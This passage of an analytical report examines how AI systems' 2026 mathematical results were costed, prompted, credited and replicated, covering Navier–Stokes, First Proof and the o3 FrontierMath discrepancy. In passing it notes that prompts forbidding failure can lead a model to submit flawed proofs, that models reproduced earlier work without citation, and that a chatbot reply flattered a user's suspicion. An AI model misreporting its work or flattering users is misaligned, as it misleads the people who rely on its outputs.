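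The agents also solved an easier problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Counting it would lower the average to $7.5 million per solution, but that average means little because the two problems took such different amounts of compute. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours, which is at most 5,000 agent-hours. Ten thousand agents working on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours would make 880,000 agent-hours. The actual total must have been lower, because OpenAI moved many of the agents to Navier–Stokes only after seeing the Euler solution, but it was still far more than the Euler problem took. OpenAI also gave the Euler solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, so it makes sense to treat it as a step towards the larger result.

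Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the run cost. The internal model was more capable than GPT‑6 Astra and may have needed more computation for each token, but OpenAI does not pay its own public prices, which presumably include a profit. The calculation also leaves out input tokens, which customers pay for separately. The agents must have read a great deal, since they exchanged 2.7 million messages on Navier–Stokes alone. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", which is consistent with $6.5 million but also with $2 million.

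None of these figures includes training the model. Leaving it out is reasonable for most purposes, because a developer trains a model once and then uses it for many things. It would be misleading only if someone compared the cost of an AI proof with the full cost of employing a mathematician, including their education.

### Was it $2,000 for one solution or for ten?

When OpenAI announced its ten advances in August 2026, the press reported the cost in two ways. Willison wrote that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) and Scientific American both gave roughly $2,000 as the total for all ten solutions.

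On its own page, OpenAI gives a single total of roughly $2,000 for the tokens "needed to find solutions to these problems". The average is therefore about $200 per solution, a tenth of the figure a reader would take from Willison's post.

The $200 figure is also based on the wrong model's prices. OpenAI used the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, but an internal version of Astra found the solutions. GPT-6 Astra launched at about twice those rates, as Epoch AI found in its own test. At Astra's prices, the ten solutions would have cost nearly $4,000, or almost $400 each.

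A larger gap comes from the problems the model failed to solve. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, describes the $2,000 as the price of "successful solution tokens". The phrase "needed to find solutions" could include failed attempts at the same ten problems, but it can hardly include attempts at other problems. thezvi reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown said the model had attempted other problems and that the company "didn't spend a lot on each problem". The blogger calls the result fantastic for $2,000 but adds that a full account would include the failed attempts and some of the cost of developing Astra.

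Without the number of problems attempted, a reader can only estimate the cost per solution by assuming a solve rate. Suppose OpenAI spent an average of $200 on every problem, solved or not. The cost per solution would be $400 at a solve rate of 50%. At 10% it would be $2,000, which would make Willison's figure correct by coincidence. At 2% it would be $10,000, the same as GPT-6 Astra's on FrontierMath Erdős. All three costs are probably too low, because failed attempts often continue until the budget runs out, while successful ones can stop early.

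The $2,000 covers only the search for the solutions. It excludes preparing the manuscripts, which people did together with the model, and writing the Lean proofs, which the model did afterward.

### Three hours of ChatGPT Pro

For its October release, OpenAI gave the compute in a different unit, putting an average result at "roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking". ChatGPT Pro is the version of the chatbot that thinks longest about a question. The three hours measure compute, not how long the internal model worked. It could have used the same compute in twenty minutes by running many processes in parallel.

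An hour of ChatGPT Pro is a familiar unit to subscribers, but it is hard to convert into other units because the compute behind it is not public. Leech and colleagues estimate that three hours correspond very roughly to 1 million to 20 million tokens, and even more roughly to $100 to $1,000. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, that many tokens would cost $50 to $1,000, so the two estimates are at least consistent with each other.

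The three hours are an average over the 372 results and leave out the failures. If the model spent three hours on each of the roughly 4,000 problems, the total was 12,000 hours:

12,000 hours ÷ 372 results = 32 hours per result

That is about $1,100 to $10,800 per result, using the range from Leech and colleagues. If only the 234 or so full solutions count, the figure rises to 51 hours, or about $1,700 to $17,000, per solution. If the model spent longer on problems it couldn't solve, say ten hours each, the compute would rise to about 100 hours per result. OpenAI could replace these guesses by publishing the total compute for all 4,000 problems.

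An average can also hide a few results that used far more compute than the rest. If 371 results used two hours each and the last one used 374, the average would still be three. The theorem on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function is an obvious candidate, since OpenAI's standard procedure did not produce it. A median, the middle value when results are ordered by compute, would describe a typical result better.

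Even at the upper end of the estimate by Leech and colleagues, all 372 results together used about 7.4 billion tokens, less than 6% of what the Navier–Stokes problem took. So if the average covers every result and the estimate is roughly right, no result in the release can have come from a run as large as the Navier–Stokes one. Leech and colleagues likewise conclude that the three hours rule out teams of 10,000 agents.

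### Why a contest clock does not limit compute

A contest's time limit does not limit compute, because a developer can run as many copies of a model at once as it has computers for. Developers often mention the time limit as if it limited both.

OpenAI and Google, which both announced gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, appear to have done something like this. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's model used substantial compute during the contest, and that there were hints of a multi-agent system. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Google as saying that its system used "parallel thinking" to explore and combine several possible solutions before answering. Neither description gives the amount of compute used.

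The Navier–Stokes run gives an idea of how many tokens AI agents could write within the Olympiad's nine-hour limit. If all 10,000 of its agents worked for the full 88 hours, each wrote an average of 148,000 tokens per hour, and the rate was higher if they worked less. At 148,000 tokens per hour, one agent would write about 1.3 million tokens in nine hours, costing $66 at GPT-6 Astra's prices, and 10,000 agents would write 13 billion, costing about $660,000.

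Time limits do help describe how hard the questions are for people. In an interview with Scientific American, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei compared tests by the time a contestant has for each problem, from about ten minutes on the AIME to 90 minutes at the Olympiad. A model that solves Olympiad problems can therefore do work that takes a talented student an hour and a half, but that time doesn't measure how much computation the model needs.

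AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026) reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores on that year's Olympiad, surpassing the gold-medal results of 2025. Once several systems have perfect scores, their scores no longer distinguish them, and the most interesting difference is how much compute each one used. A perfect score that costs $66 in compute is a much greater achievement than one that costs $660,000.

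### Dollars, tokens, hours and agents

Developers have measured compute in at least four units, and the choice of unit can make the same run look large or small. The table compares the Navier–Stokes run with GPT-6 Astra's disproof of problem 74 in the official run of FrontierMath Erdős.

| Unit | Navier–Stokes | Problem 74 | What the unit leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars, at public prices | $6.5 million | $218 | The developer's real cost, and later changes in price |
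| Output tokens | 130 billion | at most 4.4 million | How much computation each token takes |
| Hours | 88 | 15 | How many agents worked at once |
| Agents | about 10,000 | 1, which could use subagents | How long each agent worked |

Navier–Stokes took six times as many hours as problem 74, but about 30,000 times as many dollars or tokens. Hours are therefore the worst of the four measures for comparing compute, although they matter to someone waiting for an answer.

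The number of agents is not a much better measure of compute. A single agent produced most of the October results, as Dent (2026) notes in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, but single agents differ greatly in running time and cost. On FrontierMath Erdős, one agent solved problem 74 in five hours for $47, while another took 84 hours and $1,384 to disprove problem 1.

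Tokens are the best unit for comparing runs of the same model, because their number doesn't change when the price does. They are less reliable for comparing different models, since a large model does more computation per token than a small one, and some models write far more tokens than others for the same task. Willison (2026) quotes the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which found that GPT-6 Astra cost about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of coding tasks when both ran at maximum effort. Astra's tokens cost about twice as much, so it must have used only about half as many.

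Dollar figures account for such differences and are what customers care about, but they go out of date quickly. On First Proof, the cost per solution for OpenAI's model fell from $23 to $5 between June and October 2026, although the two batches had different problems. A September 2026 estimate of $10,000 per solution may be far too high for 2027 models.

A price cut can raise a benchmark score without any change in the model. Epoch AI's benchmark website specifies that the $300 limit applies at each model's standard prices. If OpenAI cut the price of GPT-6 Astra by 26%, the disproof of problem 1 would cost just under $300 instead of $405. An identical run would then solve three conjectures instead of two, and the score would rise from 2.9% to 4.4%. Readers need token counts as well as dollar costs to distinguish such a rise from an improvement in the model. Epoch AI could correct its prices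 only because it had kept the token counts for every attempt.

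## Finding out what prompts and people contributed

Two runs of the same model on the same problem, with the same budget, can differ in how much people told the model. A developer that calls a proof the model's own work is also making a claim about the prompts, and outsiders need to read the prompts to check it.

### What a prompt can carry besides the question

A prompt may suggest a method as well as state the problem. Suppose ten methods look plausible, only one works, and a model that uses the right one succeeds half the time. The model will solve the problem 5% of the time if it picks a method at random, but 50% of the time if a person names the right one in the prompt, even though the model is no better at mathematics.

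Telling a model that a solution exists also helps. A model that hasn't been told whether a conjecture is true has to divide its effort between proving and disproving it, and may reasonably put little effort into a famous open problem. Barreto and Price tried to counter this low effort by wording their prompts to make Erdős problems seem easier.

Encouraging a model to persist can stop it from settling for an easy result, even though the encouragement contains no mathematics. Willison quotes the line "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit" from the prompts Anthropic used in the summer of 2026, when it had its Claude models look for weaknesses in cryptography. The "again" suggests that somebody had already asked for harder findings.

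People can also comment on a failed draft. A comment such as "Lemma 3 is false for disconnected graphs" contributes mathematics, but even "this is wrong, try again" helps, because the person has checked the draft for the model. If a model has a 20% chance of success on each attempt and an expert sends it back up to four times, it has a 67% chance of solving the problem, assuming the attempts are independent.

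Mathematicians who use AI will naturally give it hints and corrections. This is legitimate, but the resulting solve rate measures the person and the model together, so someone without the same expertise should expect a lower one.

### The cycle double cover prompt

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which several mathematicians had proposed independently in the 1970s. The conjecture concerns graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines called edges. A cycle is a closed loop of edges, and a bridge is an edge whose removal would split a connected part of the graph in two. The conjecture says that every graph without a bridge has a collection of cycles that together use each edge exactly twice. On a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces do this, because every edge borders two faces.

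OpenAI's *Prompt used for “A proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”* contains the whole prompt, which is about two pages long. The problem statement takes up only a small part. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland describes most of the rest as scaffolding to make the model put in the necessary effort. The prompt told the model to assume that a complete proof existed, not to answer that the problem was open, and to spend at least eight hours on it "before even thinking of returning or giving up".

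Much of the text is about managing up to 64 agents. The model was to start them on very different approaches and keep most of them unaware of the leading one, so that they didn't all converge on one attractive but incomplete idea. If an approach came to depend on a lemma as hard as the conjecture itself, the model was to mark it as blocked until somebody proposed a new mechanism. Other agents had to attack every candidate proof and look for particular mistakes, such as treating a closed path that repeats an edge as a cycle.

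The prompt is public, so anyone can check whether it contains the central idea of the proof. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* quotes Bloom's suspicion that people missed the proof because the key step needs a small, counterintuitive change to the natural way of labelling the graph. The prompt doesn't mention labelling, and "flow formulations" and "algebraic viewpoints" appear only in a long list of possible approaches. So OpenAI didn't give away the key step in this prompt, although the list of likely mistakes must have saved the agents some wasted work.

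The prompt told the model to assume that the conjecture had a proof. OpenAI presumably had no private knowledge that the conjecture was true, so this was a guess, and if it had been wrong, the agents would have searched for a proof that did not exist. A developer could also run one prompt that assumes a proof and another that assumes a counterexample, then publish only the one that worked. OpenAI describes its document as the prompt that led to the proof, which doesn't rule out earlier prompts that failed. The prompt also forbids searching for a solution to "this exact conjecture or benchmark". The word "benchmark" makes little sense for a single conjecture, so OpenAI may have adapted a template that it used on other problems.

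A prompt also doesn't record what the model did. Despite the instruction about eight hours, The Decoder reports that the model finished in just under one. The prompt allowed web searches for ordinary background but not for a solution, and only a trace could show how the model used that permission. This matters because Bloom found that the core ideas go back at least to a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, which OpenAI's paper does not cite. He assumes that earlier work of this kind influenced the proof, since models usually start by finding and reading the related papers.

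Prompts like this one, which don't allow the model to report failure, probably produce more wrong answers as well as more right ones, because the model may submit a flawed proof instead. They are safest with a strict verifier. As a substitute for one, this prompt had agents attack each draft.

### One prompt to one agent

OpenAI said that almost all 372 results in its October 2026 release came from a single prompt to a single agent. Scientific American, as quoted by Slashdot, said this "would be a striking difference" from the 10,000 agents behind the Navier–Stokes proof. If OpenAI means that nobody sent the agent a second message, the claim rules out human feedback on drafts.

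A single prompt can contain any amount of help. The cycle double cover prompt was a single prompt that included a research strategy and a list of common errors, and a twenty-page proof outline would also count as one prompt. Readers can therefore learn little about hints from the number of prompts unless they can see the text.

Readers can't find out what the prompts contributed to most of the release. Leech and colleagues report that the proofs of only ten of the 372 results (2.7%) came with the prompts used and a summary of the model's attempts. The other proofs came with neither. Even if those ten prompts contain no hints and OpenAI chose them at random, up to about a quarter of the other prompts could contain hints, because a random ten would include none of the prompts with hints about 5% of the time. A hundred randomly chosen prompts without hints would lower that limit to about 3%.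 The ten are weaker evidence if OpenAI did not choose them at random.

It would be more useful to know whether OpenAI gave the same instructions for all 4,000 or so problems. Instructions that somebody wrote before seeing a problem can't hint at how to solve it. A template in which only the problem statement changed would settle most of the doubt about hints, and OpenAI could publish it on one page.

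The "almost all" also leaves out the most famous result, the theorem on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. That result came from outside the standard procedure, which could have involved more computation, several prompts, a team of agents or mathematicians who steered the work. Readers therefore can't assume that one prompt and one agent were enough to produce it.

### Traces, summaries and reconstructions

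Developers have released at least three kinds of text about how a model found a proof, and they do not always label them accurately. A full trace is everything the model wrote while working. A summary is a shorter account of the same work. A reconstruction is an explanation of how the proof was found, written afterwards, often by the model itself.

| Record | Hints from people | Dead ends | Retries |
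|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | All those in that prompt | None | None |
| Full trace with every message people sent | All those given during the attempt | All that the model wrote down | Those within the attempt, but not earlier attempts |
| Summary | Those the writer chose to mention | Some | Only if it gives a count |
| Later reconstruction | Probably few | Probably few | Probably none |

Suppose a model spends two hundred pages on three methods that fail, finds a useful lemma in a paper, receives a correction from a mathematician and then finishes the proof. The full trace contains all of this. A summary might mention two of the failed methods and leave out the correction. A reconstruction would be the most pleasant to read but the least useful for judging the model, because it might start with the lemma and omit whatever isn't needed to understand why the proof works.

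For the ten advances of August 2026, according to Willison, the model wrote a document that "reconstructs how the proof came together" from traces that OpenAI kept private. He considered this decently transparent but wanted to see the prompts. Leech and colleagues object that the texts OpenAI called "reasoning traces" in the October release were compressed summaries.

Full traces would have helped with a dispute over two of the August results. One is a proof that improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fill a space of a thousand or more dimensions. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the mathematician Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University says that this proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016. The paper presented the argument as original, which Miller considers effectively plagiarism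 and believes points to research misconduct. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge who criticised the announcement of another result, thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best with the citations in the paper but that its publicity was less careful.

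A trace could show whether the model opened the 2016 paper, quoted it from memory or worked through the argument without mentioning a source. The last case would remain ambiguous, because a model can reproduce an argument from its training without naming the source. DeepMind's team had the same problem when it checked Aletheia's logs.

A full trace covers only one attempt. If a developer runs a model 50 times and publishes the full trace of the one success, readers will see every dead end in that run but none of the 49 failed runs, so they still need a count of the attempts.

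### The first round of First Proof

In the first round of First Proof, in February 2026, developers ran their own systems on the ten problems, so the limits on human help mattered. According to The Sociable, the rules barred human mathematical input. They also gave AI systems "only one shot to answer each question", because the organisers had no objective way to measure a model's share of a joint solution.

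OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) calls the company's supervision of the model limited but lists several ways people took part. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. After experts commented on some proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them. They also passed drafts between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts.

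How far this conflicts with a ban on mathematical input is debatable. The strategies came from the model, and asking for a clearer proof is different from supplying one. But recognising the promising strategy among several takes mathematical judgement, which accounted for the rise from 5% to 50% in the example of the ten methods. Sending a proof back after expert feedback can also lead the model to repair a gap it had missed, even if the request mentions only clarity.

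OpenAI was still training the model at the same time. The researcher James Lee recalls that it first solved problems 9 and 10, then problem 6 as training continued, and problem 4 two days later. The answers therefore came from several versions of the model, and perhaps no single version solved as many problems as OpenAI counted.

OpenAI submitted answers to all ten problems on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that at least six (problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had a high chance of being correct, but conceded that the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired". By 20 February OpenAI had concluded from the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis that its answer to problem 2 was wrong. It lowered its count to at least five, with several other answers still under review.

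OpenAI later added an appendix to its proofs with example prompts that "aim to simulate" its staff's interactions with the models. These give an idea of the style of help people gave, but they are not necessarily what anybody typed, so a reader can't use them to check whether someone gave a hint about problem 6.

Google DeepMind reported that its system had solved six of the ten problems autonomously. A newsletter post, *DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof*, says DeepMind broke the single-shot rule. According to the post, after the system produced its first answer, a person gave it another prompt, telling it to act as an expert reviewer, search for logical fallacies and mark the proof as wrong or fixable. The post also accuses DeepMind of hiding its scaffolding and using extreme amounts of compute. Its verdict deserves little weight because it reads like a chatbot's reply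 to a user who already suspected cheating, including the line "you are 100% correct".

The objection about the second prompt is still worth considering. DeepMind says it followed the rule, and the quoted prompt is generic enough that somebody could have written it before seeing any of the answers, so it adds no mathematics about a particular problem. If DeepMind used it the same way on every problem, it is best seen as part of the harness, like the agents that looked for flaws in each draft of the cycle double cover proof. The objection would be much stronger if a person decided case by case whether to use the prompt, or repeated it until the answer looked right. The charge of hidden scaffolding is odd, because the post's source for the prompt is the appendix to DeepMind's own paper.

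A checking step can still raise DeepMind's score above that of a model that answers only once. The scores of five for OpenAI and six for DeepMind are therefore a poor basis for ranking the two companies, because their systems had different kinds of help. A difference of one problem in ten would mean little even under identical conditions. First Proof avoided most of these arguments in June by running the systems itself.

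### The Navier–Stokes dispute

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement described the prompts in some detail but did not include them. The official problem has four versions. Proving either A or B would show that the fluid always behaves well, and proving either C or D would show that it can break down. OpenAI gave the two pairs to separate groups of agents, so these prompts did not reveal which answer was right. After the agents had solved the easier Euler problem, OpenAI added that solution to the Navier–Stokes prompts. Later it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof received such guidance.

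By this account, people decided where the effort went, and the agents supplied the mathematics in the follow-up prompts. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says OpenAI first told him that the model had received only the problem statement. Later in the same conversation, he says, he learned that a team had been working on the problem, that it had started with easier questions and that somebody had used Codex to write the prompt he had seen. OpenAI's published account is closer to this later version. OpenAI says it offered Buckmaster and his collaborator access to all its prompts.

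That collaborator is Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but worked with Buckmaster privately. In August 2026 the two had used several companies' models to prove that the Euler equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Rumours about their work then spread, and on 1 September OpenAI heard that somebody had solved two Millennium problems and started its own effort that day. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the rumour concerned Anthropic's models and that "We were curious if ours could do it too".

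Both sides therefore agree that OpenAI started after hearing a rumour. The rumour was wrong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force, not Navier–Stokes. Even a false report that a problem has been solved can persuade a company to spend millions of dollars on it. Solving a problem soon after people have made progress on a closely related one also doesn't show that a model would do as well on a Millennium problem that nobody was close to solving.

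The more serious disagreement is about whether OpenAI benefited from the pair's unpublished mathematics. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI turned its attention to outside forces after learning about their work, according to Scientific American. He thinks a model was unlikely to find this direction within days from the problem statement alone, because hardly anyone else was pursuing it. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions and says he got no answer. He stresses that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data and that he is not accusing anyone.

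At a press briefing, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied any influence: "We did not use their prompt or models or proof" (Howlett, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was released, and points out that its Euler result differs because it involves no outside force. Howlett notes, however, that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's.

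A similar method is weak evidence of copying here, because the approach was already public. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, both teams relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. By 2023 they had proved that a version of the Euler equations can break down under a rough outside force, by combining infinitely many well-behaved layers. The remaining difficulty was keeping the combined force smooth. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found the approach without Buckmaster and Alpöge. Versions C and D of the official problem also allow an outside force.

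A contribution through training is harder to rule out. OpenAI acknowledges that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" may have helped improve its models, although it considers this unlikely. De-identification removes information about who wrote something but not necessarily the mathematics, so a draft of a proof could still be useful to a model. The dates also allow for this, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had a computer-checked proof for Euler by 22 August and OpenAI says it had been training the internal model since 28 August.

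Whether their drafts could have entered the training data also depends on the kind of account they used. Axios reports that OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default, while people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out. Willison complains that AI companies don't explain how they use data to "improve" a model, and asks how likely his partial solution to a famous problem would be to help somebody else finish it first. OpenAI could answer much of this by searching the training data for distinctive passages from the drafts and publishing the results.

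Even if the drafts did help, the Navier–Stokes proof would still be correct, since Lean has checked it. But the result would be weaker evidence of what the model can do alone, and of how likely it is to solve problems whose partial solutions nobody has typed into a chatbot. The suspicion that OpenAI used the pair's work directly is unproven on the public evidence, and OpenAI denies it. The company does concede that the work may have had an indirect effect through training.

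### What the main announcements disclosed

People also contribute after a model has finished. In May 2026 OpenAI privately asked several mathematicians to verify its unit distance proof, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. One of them, Will Sawin, soon improved on the model's arrangement of points, so a reader who sees the better bound in a later paper should credit it to him, not the model. The announcement reportedly came with 125 pages of the model's reasoning, but it is unclear whether these are the full trace.

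The later announcements also differ in what they reveal about human help. An expert committee accepted OpenAI's October proof about Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics, which settles half of a Millennium problem. But the committee found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier human work, according to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). A team of agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano produced Google DeepMind's December proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which concerns the statistics of objects in number theory, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). Readers would need the messages between Pagano and the agents to know how much of the mathematics was his.

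The author's name on a paper does not show what prompts were used. Anthropic listed its model Claude as the author of its counterexample for the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), reports that an internal model found the argument and that Anthropic's researchers confirmed it.

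In the table, "unknown" does not mean that the developer refused to disclose something, especially in the last four rows, where more details may well be public. "Failures" includes both failed attempts at the same problem and unsuccessful work on others.

| Result, 2026 | Model named | Prompt | Trace | Cost | Failures | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance, May | No, an internal OpenAI model | Unknown | 125 pages reported, completeness unknown | Unknown | Number unknown | Yes |
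| Ten advances, August | Internal version of Astra | Not published | Reconstruction only | Roughly $2,000 for all ten solutions, as Scientific American reports OpenAI's figure; Willison reports it as under $2,000 for each | Some, number unknown | Yes |
| Navier–Stokes, September | No, an internal OpenAI model | Described, not published with the announcement | Unknown | "Millions of dollars" | Five other Millennium problems stopped early, the rest unknown | Yes |
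| October release | No, an internal OpenAI model | For ten results | Summaries for ten results | Average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | About 3,600 problems | Complete for 42% by 10 October |
| Yang–Mills, October | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Invariant subspace problem, December | Claude, an internal version | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
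| Cohen–Lenstra, one case, December | Internal version of Gemini 4 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, for the main theorems |

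## Trying to repeat a reported result

Researchers use the word "replication" for four different activities. Each needs different materials, and a success in one can leave the others undone.

### Four activities called replication

| Activity | What an outsider needs | What a success establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the proof again | The proof | The theorem is true |
| Rerunning the same model with the same prompt | The same model version, prompt, harness and budget | The first success was not a fluke |
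| Running another model on the same problem | The problem, and a model that has not seen the solution | The result does not depend on one developer's model |
| Measuring the solve rate on fresh problems | New problems of similar difficulty, and a verifier | How often the system solves problems of that kind |

A published proof lets outsiders check the proof but not repeat the attempt that produced it. OpenAI announced its unit distance result together with a companion paper in which Alon, Bloom and colleagues gave a shorter, somewhat more general version of the argument that they had verified themselves. OpenAI also released an abridged version of the model's chain of thought, but not the model. Mathematicians can therefore be sure that the conjecture is false, but nobody outside the company can test whether the model would disprove it again. Similarly, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical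 Research* (2026) records that all ten advances of August 2026 came with Lean certificates, so anyone can recheck them, but the model was still unreleased.

The cycle double cover conjecture is a rare case where outsiders had most of what they needed for a rerun. OpenAI published the prompt and, according to Scientific American, timed the proof to coincide with the full public release of GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who ran that prompt ten times and got eight correct proofs would know much more about the model's reliability than they could learn from the original proof alone. They would have to block web searches, because the proof is now online.

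A looser way to repeat a result is to use the same model with a different prompt. Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* describes an MIT doctoral student and a pair of University of California cryptographers who used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in different ways on one problem. Both efforts led to proofs, so the success probably didn't depend on one lucky prompt. But anyone who tried the problem and failed had little reason to report it.

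Two models given the same prompt may answer different questions. *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026) describes giving one prompt to two public models, Gemini Deep Think 3.1 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5. The prompt asked whether a bound for the randomized Kaczmarz algorithm, a method for solving systems of linear equations, holds for some constant C. The researchers later noticed that their wording did not quite rule out a C that depends on the size of the system. In some runs Gemini interpreted the prompt that way, which makes the problem considerably easier. Anyone who reruns a prompt therefore has to check which question the model answered and whether the answer is right.

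Measuring how a system will do on new problems requires testing it on fresh ones, which none of these activities does. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the project's first batch, ten problems whose proofs had never appeared online, as an informal experiment in which the organisers neither enforced rules nor graded the solutions. They used that experience to design the second batch as a more formal benchmark.

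### The disagreement over o3 and o3-mini

The best documented failure to repeat a mathematical score concerns two outdated OpenAI models. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. On 31 January 2025, OpenAI released a smaller model, o3-mini, and reported that it solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt with high reasoning effort and a Python tool (OpenAI, 2025). The company called these numbers "provisional".

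Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, got much lower scores when it tested the released models:

| Model | OpenAI's score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 25.2% | about 10% |
| o3-mini, high effort | over 32% | 11% |

*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) dates Epoch AI's o3 results to 18 April 2025, four months after the announcement. Until then, the public had only OpenAI's figure.

The two sets of scores conflict less than they appear to in the table. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Elliot Glazer, then Epoch AI's lead mathematician, pointed out that each OpenAI announcement contained two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch AI's results are close to the lower scores. Glazer did not know exactly what the higher scores meant, but was fairly sure that no member of the public could get that performance from the model. The lower scores were therefore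 always the better guide to what a subscriber would get.

### Which explanations anyone could test

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives possible reasons for the gaps: OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more inference compute or a different set of problems. Another possible reason for the o3 gap is that OpenAI released a different version of the model from the one it had announced.

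The difference in problems was the easiest to test. OpenAI may have used an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. At 32%, o3-mini would have solved about 58 of the 180. Suppose that all 180 were also in the larger set and that the model could solve none of the other 110:

58 ÷ 290 = 20%

That is still well above the 11% that Epoch AI measured. The same calculation for o3 gives 16%, against a measured score of about 10%. The choice of problems could therefore explain part of each gap, but probably not all of it. Epoch AI could have estimated that part more precisely, without rerunning either model, by recalculating its scores on the problems that the two sets shared.

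Outsiders could only partly test the compute explanation. Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI's Mark Chen had attributed the score of over 25% to aggressive compute settings. Glazer had read the reasoning traces from o3-mini's high-scoring run and described them as extremely long, with the model often catching its own errors and backtracking. Epoch AI's harness limited the tokens for each problem. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold because models were increasingly reaching it. The limit is now a million tokens, so it was presumably about 100,000 before. Epoch AI could have raised it sooner to see how much the scores improved, but could not give the released models compute settings that OpenAI didn't offer.

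Python access alone cannot explain the gap, because Epoch AI's harness also let the model run Python. Other parts of OpenAI's harness may have mattered, but only OpenAI could test that. It could have run its models in Epoch AI's harness or published its own harness.

ARC Prize, an outside organisation, tested both versions of o3, although on a different benchmark. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) compares their scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The December preview had scored 76% with low compute and 88% with high compute. The released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the two were different models and that the released one could not use as much compute.

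This makes the difference in model version a convincing part of the explanation for o3, but doesn't show how much of the FrontierMath gap it caused. The two models were also trained differently. OpenAI said the preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, which would not help on FrontierMath. Epoch AI never published its own FrontierMath score for the preview, so nobody could separate the effect of the model from the effect of the compute.

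ARC Prize also tried the released o3 at its high setting, but the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks. Of those answers, 82% were right. The easier tasks tended to come back first, so this figure may make the released model look closer to the preview than it is. If the 63 missing answers count as wrong, the score is 30%. ARC Prize left the run off its leaderboard because either figure could mislead.

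### Who can see the FrontierMath problems

OpenAI paid for most of FrontierMath, the benchmark on which it announced o3's score. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI has the statements and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was setting aside. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and did so only around the time of the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know OpenAI was involved, and Epoch AI conceded that it should have been more open with them.

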